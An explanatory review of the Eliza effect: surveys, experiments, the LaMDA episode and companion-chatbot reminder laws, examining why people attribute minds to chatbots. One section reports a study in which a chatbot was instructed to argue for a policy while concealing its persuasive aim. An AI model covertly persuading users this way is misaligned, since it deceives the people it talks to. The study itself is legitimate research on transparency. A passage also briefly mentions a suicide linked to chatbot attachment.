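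Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their time to be patchy at reasoning. Models have since improved, so someone who infers from a chatbot's fluent explanation that it can solve a problem will be right more often. But if she relies only on fluency, her reasoning is still poor, because she would have drawn the same conclusion about an equally fluent model that could not solve the problem.

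Two imaginary programs show how the fluency account differs from the Gricean one. One prints elegant paragraphs unrelated to the user's question, and the other gives correct answers in broken English. If people judge minds by fluency, they should give the first program more credit. If they judge by how easily they can see a reply as cooperative, they should favor the second, because its answers plainly serve the user's purpose. ELIZA is an awkward example for the fluency account. Its sentences were grammatical, but many were short stock remarks such as "Please go on", and much of the rest reused the user's own words. It showed little linguistic skill, although in 1966 any English sentence from a computer might have seemed remarkable.

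The fluency account is also more about intelligence than feeling. A well-written letter from a bank suggests that its writer can reason, but not that the writer is sad. People who credit a chatbot with feelings must have another reason for doing so.

### What surveys have found

In the best-known survey of attributed consciousness, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT. Participants answered on a scale from 1, certain that ChatGPT was not having conscious experiences, to 100, certain that it was (Live Science, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*). According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, and those who used it more were more likely to think so.

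Other researchers have asked different questions. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) use successive rounds of a US survey that includes a question about whether sentient AI already exists. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked for a probability in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), and their definition of subjective experience covered perceptions, such as seeing and hearing, as well as feelings of pleasure and pain. Imagining the Digital Future (2025) surveyed people who use language models, and CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports what people in many countries had felt while using AI.

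| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, published 2024 | 300 US adults | Whether ChatGPT has conscious experience, from 1 to 100 | 67% allowed some possibility |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | US adults, nationally representative | Whether some AI is sentient now | About 20% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers | Probability that AI has subjective experience now | Median 5% for the public, 1% for researchers |
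| Pauketat and colleagues, late 2024 | 1,099 US adults, nationally representative | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Imagining the Digital Future, January 2025 | 500 US users of language models | Whether the model seems to express sadness | 11% yes |
| CIP, 2025 | 1,023 people, from a panel covering over 70 countries | Whether an AI had "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious" | 36.3% yes |

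Colombatto's figure of 67 per cent doesn't support her remark that for most of the general public, AI consciousness "is already a reality", because it includes people who chose 5 on the scale and so were almost certain that ChatGPT was not conscious. The result is compatible with the much more sceptical one from Dreksler and colleagues, since a median of 5 per cent means that at least half the public put the probability at 5 per cent or higher. When people could answer only yes, no or not sure, fewer than one in five said that sentient AI existed.

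The wording of the other questions also matters, because someone who answered yes to CIP's question may have felt that an AI understood her emotions without thinking it was conscious. She may also have dismissed the feeling a moment later. A user who says that a model seems to express sadness doesn't necessarily think it is sad, just as someone can hear sadness in piano music without thinking the piano is sad.

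Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected the idea that AI is conscious, while people in Southern Europe were more open to it. Those who had felt that an AI might be conscious cited personal experiences, while those who had not tended to rule it out in principle. People may therefore have had similar conversations but disagreed about whether a machine could be conscious at all. The Gricean account does not obviously explain this, because expecting a relevant reply does not require an opinion about machine consciousness.

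It is unclear whether people attribute more of a mind to chatbots as they use them more. Pauketat and colleagues repeated their survey with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. In this group, 64 per cent had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the nationally representative group. Yet only 11 per cent thought that sentient AI existed, and 64 per cent said that it did not. The Prolific group was also more educated and less religious, so this does not show that experience makes people sceptical. But it counts against reading Colombatto and Fleming's result as evidence that conversation itself persuades people that a chatbot is conscious. That result may instead arise because people who already suspect that ChatGPT is conscious enjoy using it more.

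Surveys also can't easily distinguish a belief from a way of speaking. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes genuine beliefs from mere verbal endorsement and points out that genuine beliefs would be more worrying because they could lead people to trust chatbots too much. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 review, cites research in which users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none. They did so most reliably when the system produced language and responded to their actions. The habit version of the Gricean explanation predicts this, although the users could also have been speaking metaphorically, as people do about thermostats.

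Whether people who attribute a mind to a chatbot also trust it more depends on which mental states they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from experience, such as emotion and consciousness. People who attributed more intelligence to a model were more willing to take its advice, but those who attributed more experience to it were not. People can therefore rely too much on a chatbot even when they are sure it feels nothing, and overestimating its feelings need not make them rely on it more.

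Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, while most AI researchers did not. The public's view offers another route to believing that a chatbot is conscious. Someone who holds it and gets good counselling from a chatbot can conclude that the chatbot must feel something, without looking for a hidden purpose in anything it prints.

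### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was sentient. He had been testing the internal system for discriminatory language. *Personality testing of large language models* reports his claim that LaMDA could perceive, and express thoughts and feelings such as worry, as well as a human child could. Google rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient and later dismissed him.

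Lemoine published a transcript he had assembled from several conversations with LaMDA. Early in it, he says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. LaMDA replies that it wants everyone to understand that it is a person. This is very weak evidence of sentience, because Google had trained the model to continue dialogues sensibly, and agreeing is a sensible reply to such a question. If a model without feelings would agree as readily as a model with them, its agreement should not change anyone's opinion.

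A later part of the transcript fits Grice's account more closely. LaMDA's output had included stories about things that could not have happened to it, such as being in a classroom. Lemoine said he knew it was an AI and had not done these things, and asked what it was trying to communicate with statements that were not literally true. The reply was that it was trying to empathise. A hearer who meets an obvious falsehood can decide that the speaker is unreliable or assume that the speaker means something else. Lemoine's question assumed the second, though another tester might have recorded the classroom story as an error.

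The Gricean account explains how Lemoine dealt with the false statements better than it explains his main conclusion. He did not have to infer that LaMDA had feelings, because its replies stated this openly. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which compares how people judge animals and AI, attributes his claim to the program's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. It presents his case as evidence that people with technical expertise can also confuse fluent language with consciousness. His expertise may have mattered less than his religious beliefs. He told the *Washington Post* that he had concluded LaMDA was a person as a priest, not as a scientist.

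Four years later the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an article suggesting that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026). This is a weaker claim than Lemoine's, because even someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent, like the median member of the US public, can agree that a chatbot may be conscious. To accuse someone of the Eliza effect for saying so, a critic would have to know what probability that person assigns and show that the evidence supports a lower one.

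### Which features make a chatbot seem conscious

ELIZA used the word "I", and in Weizenbaum's printed dialogue it replied that it was sorry to hear the user was depressed. Today's chatbots can write at length about their feelings, express uncertainty, remember earlier conversations and speak aloud. Researchers have begun to examine which of these features affect people's judgements.

*AI models as consciousness attributors*, a 2026 paper, summarises an earlier survey in which people judged dialogue from language models. Their judgements of consciousness depended less on how much the model seemed to know than on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports similar effects for remarks such as "I might be wrong", for an emotional tone and for references to the speaker's own past.

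Remarks like these describe a mind directly. "I might be wrong" describes a speaker who has an opinion and has considered how reliable it is. To believe in that mind, a reader only has to assume that the speaker is truthful, which is Grice's maxim of quality, and doesn't have to work out any implicature. ELIZA's question about the boyfriend contained no such description, so its user had to infer a mind from the question's apparent purpose.

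In the survey that *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises, the same feature made a model seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others. This makes average effects misleading. If a model's claim to feel sad raises its consciousness rating by 20 points for half the readers and lowers it by 18 for the other half, the average rises by only one point, although every reader has reacted strongly. Some readers may take the claim as a report of a feeling, and others as a sign that the developers wrote or encouraged such lines.

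When Agnew and colleagues asked people around the world what would convince them that an AI was conscious, statements of empathy did worst:

- 58.3 per cent said that spontaneous questions suggesting real curiosity would be somewhat or very convincing.
- 54.3 per cent said this of significant learning and adaptation over time.
- 49.5 per cent said it of an AI discussing its own goals, motives or intentions.
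- 36.5 per cent said it of statements of empathy.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that expressions of emotion make a model seem conscious, but sympathising with a user is different from claiming to have an emotion, and people may not know what would convince them. When Agnew and colleagues asked what an AI had done to give this impression, 39 participants agreed that it had said it understood human feelings. Two other answers were about how well its replies fitted. Forty-five participants agreed that it had given the feedback they expected, and 34 agreed with "She understood exactly what I meant". The latter two answers support Weizenbaum's observation that people feel understood when a reply is relevant, even if it contains no claim about feelings.

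The figure for learning suggests that memory matters too. A chatbot that brings up last month's job interview gives the user a reason to think it has followed her life, as ELIZA's delayed question about the boyfriend did. With the chatbot, this impression may be partly correct if it stored what she said and used that to choose a relevant question, though this would not mean that it cared how the interview went.

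Most of the evidence on voice comes from robots. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists voice among the features that lead people to anthropomorphize a robot, along with a human shape, gestures and seeming to belong to the user's own group. The pronoun "I" is not necessary for a social response. The computer tutor in the 1994 politeness experiment called itself "this computer", and students still appeared to be polite to it, although that result did not replicate.

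*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* separates a machine's human features from the conclusions users draw about its mind. Developers create many of these features. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's expression of sympathy. Today's developers choose a chatbot's name and voice, decide whether it keeps a memory of past conversations, and train it on people's judgements of which replies are better. A model would probably write "I" without anyone planning it, because the people who wrote its training text did, but developers could train it to write "this program" instead. These choices help to explain why one chatbot seems more human than another, but not why two users of the same chatbot disagree about whether it has a mind. Differences in the users' loneliness, need to predict its behaviour and beliefs about machines help to explain that disagreement.

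### Attributions that may be correct

These theories all explain why people attribute minds, but a belief with such causes can still be true. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call people inflationists if they think at least some attributions of mental states to language models are warranted, and deflationists if they think none are. Deflationists may argue that a model's clever behaviour breaks down on unfamiliar tasks, or that something other than a mind explains it. Grzankowski and colleagues think both arguments are powerful but neither rules out every attribution. They would accept ordinary talk of a model's knowledge, beliefs and desires as provisional evidence, as long as these words carry no heavy assumptions about what a mind is. They are more cautious about consciousness.

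As Shevlin explains, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts people's behaviour so well because beliefs and desires really exist in their brains. If the same talk predicts a chatbot's replies, this may be further reason to think that the chatbot has something similar. But developers train chatbots on text written by people with beliefs and desires, and a program that reproduced the patterns in that text closely enough would be predictable in the same terms, whether or not it had beliefs of its own.

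Role-play complicates the argument further. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain who thinks the earth is flat. If she attributes that belief to the chatbot, she can correctly predict that it will refuse to sail too far west. But if she ends the role-play and asks about the shape of the earth, it will answer that the earth is round, so her predictions were about the character. The helpful assistant that users ordinarily meet may be another character, one the developers chose. If so, successful predictions about the assistant do not settle what the program itself believes.

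Consciousness is harder to settle by prediction, because a chatbot that felt nothing might produce the same replies as one that did. Most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, according to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody knows, including the experts. He warns of "mass delusion on an enormous scale" if people come to love and make sacrifices for machines that only seem conscious, but also rejects the view that conscious AI is obviously impossible in the near future. If he is right, people who are certain that a chatbot has feelings, or certain that it could not have any, are going beyond the evidence.

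## What changes when people are told, reminded or shown how the program works

Weizenbaum expected people to stop being impressed by a program once they understood it. His 1966 article begins with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that an observer who learns how a program works thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to a shelf of curios. He thought few programs needed this reassessment more than ELIZA, and he described its workings so that readers would think less of it. Yet his secretary, who had watched him work on the program, still wanted to be alone when she used it.

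Weizenbaum's claim and the secretary's request are compatible, because they involve different kinds of knowledge. A person can know that her partner is a machine without thinking about it while she types, so a reminder may matter even if it tells her nothing new. She can also keep this in mind without knowing how the machine produces its replies. The secretary knew what ELIZA was, but Weizenbaum does not say whether she knew about keywords and templates. The users Turkle described in 1984 are harder to reconcile with his claim, since they understood how ELIZA worked and used this to keep the conversation lifelike. But even they may have regarded the program as a curio, because people can enjoy a magic trick after learning how it is done.

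### Labels on messages of support

Many experiments on labels ask people to rate a message of comfort or advice. Some vary both who wrote the message and who the reader thinks wrote it, which separates the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed source.

*AI can help people feel heard* found that messages from an AI made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but that recipients felt less heard if they believed an AI had written the message. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which discusses this result, adds that the two effects cancelled out when every message was correctly labelled, so people felt equally heard and understood by the AI and by humans.

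Ratings of answers to medical questions show a similar pattern. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and physicians' answers averaged 2.60. Participants also rated any answer higher when they believed a physician had written it, so chatbot answers labeled as a physician's received the highest ratings.

*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, that found the same penalty for AI. People saw identical AI-generated replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought humans had written them. The penalty can be small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice supposedly from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Both labels that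 mentioned AI lowered the ratings for empathy and reliability by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but neither affected how comprehensible people found the advice. People apparently understood the advice equally well and changed only their opinion of what lay behind it.

The drop may have little to do with machines. In *The illusion of empathy*, participants rated the authenticity of a supportive message, learned who had supposedly sent it, and rated it again. Each group had 40 people.

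| Supposed sender | Authenticity before | Authenticity after |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 3.78 | 2.08 |
| A friend | 3.83 | 4.35 |
| An unknown person | 3.80 | 2.15 |

A message from a stranger lost almost as much as a message from an AI. Participants seem to have cared whether they had a relationship with the sender, and they had none with either the stranger or the AI.

When readers think a person wrote a chatbot's message, the penalty shows how much of their response depended on that mistake. The Eliza effect concerns the response that remains when they know a program wrote it. In the experiment with correct labels, people who knew that a program had replied felt as well understood as people who knew that a human had, which suggests that this remaining response can be considerable. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also describes a study in which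 people who disclosed their emotions for 25 minutes benefited equally whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. However, people can feel understood, or feel better, without concluding that the program understood them.

People may also prefer a human when they have the choice, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found. It also discusses an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply. The more participants suspected that an AI had edited the supposedly human replies, the less empathetic they rated them.

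### A label during a conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label on people who were talking to a chatbot themselves. They asked 1,500 UK adults to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation. The chatbot argued for the policy and had been instructed to use facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. A second saw a notice before the conversation that the content was AI-generated, and a banner on the screen throughout. A third saw both and also read the chatbot's instructions.

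Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label also had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about five points on a 100-point scale.

The label gave participants little new information. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98 per cent correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

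Participants who read the instructions changed their opinion by only 6.3 points. They reported arguing back more and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot. Unlike the label, the instructions gave them a reason to doubt that their partner was just trying to inform them. This fits the reasoning version of the Gricean explanation, in which people draw fewer conclusions from a partner's words once they have evidence that the partner isn't cooperating. But persuasion is only indirect evidence about the Eliza effect, because good arguments can change a person's mind even if she doesn't think the chatbot understands anything.

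### Reminders and the laws that require them

The people in that experiment talked briefly to a chatbot they had never used before, but users of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, may return for months. New York and California now require companies that operate companion chatbots to remind some or all users that the chatbot is not human.

New York's law requires operators to state clearly to every user that they are "not communicating with a human" (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but the opening notice is required only once a day. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

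California's SB 243 requires less for adults. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing that it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are interacting with AI. According to a California Legislature analysis, at least every three hours the operator must also remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. A California State Assembly committee considered an earlier version of the bill that would have required reminders every three hours for all users.

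The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such rules in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that the rules are based on the assumption that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it cannot feel. But several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and form strong attachments anyway.

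Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could make matters worse. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human might therefore encourage the closeness it is supposed to prevent. It could also hurt a lonely person whose only comfort is the chatbot. They fear that, in the most extreme case, reminding a user that the companion does not exist in this world could lead the user to think about suicide. They point out that a young person who died by suicide had written about wanting to join a chatbot in its reality.

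Other research supports their claim that people can know what a chatbot is and still become attached to it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew the chatbot was artificial. People with strong attachments are probably more likely to write such posts, so the study can't show how common these feelings are, or whether knowing the chatbot was artificial protected users who didn't post.

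*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) supports the point about confiding. People who saw an AI as distinctly non-human, but also as thinking the way they did, had about 11 times the baseline group's odds of telling it deeply personal things. These users knew that the AI was not human but still felt that it understood them. The result is only a correlation, and people may have confided in an AI first and then decided that it thought as they did.

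The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker. If users already know that a chatbot is not human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. The reminder could still hurt them, just as a reminder of a death can hurt someone who has not forgotten it. But nothing in the university's account shows that a reminder contributed to the young person's suicide. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not reject all reminders. They want researchers to find the best wording and measure the effect on emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). No trial of reminders every few hours appears to have come out since.

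A notice at the start of a conversation can stop people from mistaking a program for a person, which is the aim of California's rule for adults. The evidence gives little reason to expect that repeating the notice every three hours will weaken the Eliza effect or make users less attached. California's reminder to minors might still help by getting them to take a break, whatever they believe about the chatbot.

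### Teaching people how language models work

Labelling a program doesn't show people how it produces its replies, so none of these studies tests Weizenbaum's claim about explanation. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. All three videos included a short introduction to how language models learn from data. One then explained the mechanism that produces the text, another described the models as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

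The video about the mechanism did not lower these ratings compared with no video. The companion video raised them to an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other groups, even though its viewers had just learned how the models are trained. Ratings also rose for capacities that the video had not mentioned. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in another 604 people nine months later.

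Some of these attributions were already too low for the explanation to reduce much. People who had not seen the companion video rated language models' emotional capacities at only 1.62 on average, so most of them already thought that the models had hardly any. They rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 4.47 on average. Some of those attributions may be correct, and a good explanation shouldn't remove correct ones.

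A five-minute video about a language model also explains much less than Weizenbaum's article did about ELIZA. His readers could see which rule had produced each reply, but a viewer of the video still can't tell why the model gave a particular answer, and is unlikely to think she could have written the program herself. A fairer test of Weizenbaum's claim would use ELIZA itself. Participants would talk to DOCTOR, half of them would study the script, and then all of them would talk to DOCTOR again and rate how well it had understood them.

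The video about the mechanism did affect how people used a model's answers. In the later experiment, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, and half of its answers contradicted themselves. People who had seen the mechanism video accepted 57 per cent of the contradictory answers, compared with 62 per cent among all participants. They did not rely on Theta less in general, since they accepted 87 per cent of its consistent answers.

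Practical experience can make people feel closer to a program. Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021), in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, taught 47 students aged 11 to 18 to build their own conversations for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The lessons took two and a half hours a day for five days and also covered how such systems work. Afterwards the students rated Alexa as more intelligent than before (6.0 out of 7, up from 5.6) and felt closer to it. Their ratings of how alive and how human-like it was did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have felt closer to Alexa after a week of using it without lessons. Pride in what they had built may also have made them feel closer to it.

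Weizenbaum's word "magic" has better support. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in data from several countries and six further studies that people who know less about AI are usually more receptive to it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical, rather than simply more capable, and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities. This fits Weizenbaum's observer, who loses his sense of wonder when he understands a program. But awe is different from believing that a program understands or cares, and the finding does not show that teaching people about AI would change either.

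How other people describe a program may matter more than a lesson about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing that an AI "generates" rather than "thinks", along with better education, design and disclosure, and warns that no single measure will be enough. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that neutral wording could avoid leading people to attribute more to a program, though it may not reduce what they already attribute to it.

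### An illusion, or a response that needs no false belief

One explanation is that the Eliza effect works like a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line looks longer. Someone who measures the lines will believe they are equal but still see one as longer. A chatbot's reply might also seem to come from someone who understands, no matter what the user knows about the chatbot.

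*LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that this could arise from a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog expresses similar doubt that a warning on a chatbot's page can override such deep tendencies. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a program that helps people think differently about stress, one participant knew the messages came from a bot but still felt it was trying to be sympathetic. Another found its imitation of empathy annoying, so if this is an illusion, not everyone has it to the same degree.

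*On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* offers some further support. It distinguishes an explicit belief that a chatbot has a mind from an implicit tendency to treat it as having one. Participants' responses to the chatbot's emotional support depended on the implicit tendency but not on the explicit belief. An illusion could produce this difference, because it would influence even people who sincerely deny that the chatbot has a mind. However, the study had only about 90 participants, and the researchers could not randomly assign the tendency.

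The comparison doesn't fit all the evidence. Learning that the lines are equal doesn't make them look any more equal, but labels do lower people's ratings of empathy and authenticity. Those ratings might show only what people conclude after thinking it over. But in the experiments on brain responses, people's beliefs about who or what wrote a text changed their brains' responses to odd words within half a second, which suggests that what people know can affect even their early reactions.

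The other explanation is that many responses never depended on a false belief, so learning the truth doesn't change them. A user may feel better because she has put a problem into words, because the reply contained good advice, or because a program cannot think less of her. She may also knowingly play along with a character. This would explain why people become attached to companions they know are artificial, and why low ratings for emotional capacities don't rule out such attachment. It would also mean that attachment alone is not evidence of the Eliza effect, because a user can miss a chatbot without overestimating it.

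Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking people both how a reply seemed to them and what they believed about it. A user who has the illusion would say that something seemed to understand her, although she knows it did not. A user whose response needed no false belief could say that nothing seemed to understand her, but that the reply helped. A third user might think that a present-day chatbot really did follow her reasoning, and neither answer would fit her view. She may know that it is an AI and still be right, because an AI label is not evidence that it failed to follow her.

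If the effect is an illusion for some users, knowing how the program works could still keep them from being misled, even if the illusion persists. People who watched the video about how language models work attributed as many mental capacities to the models as people who hadn't, but they were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted itself.
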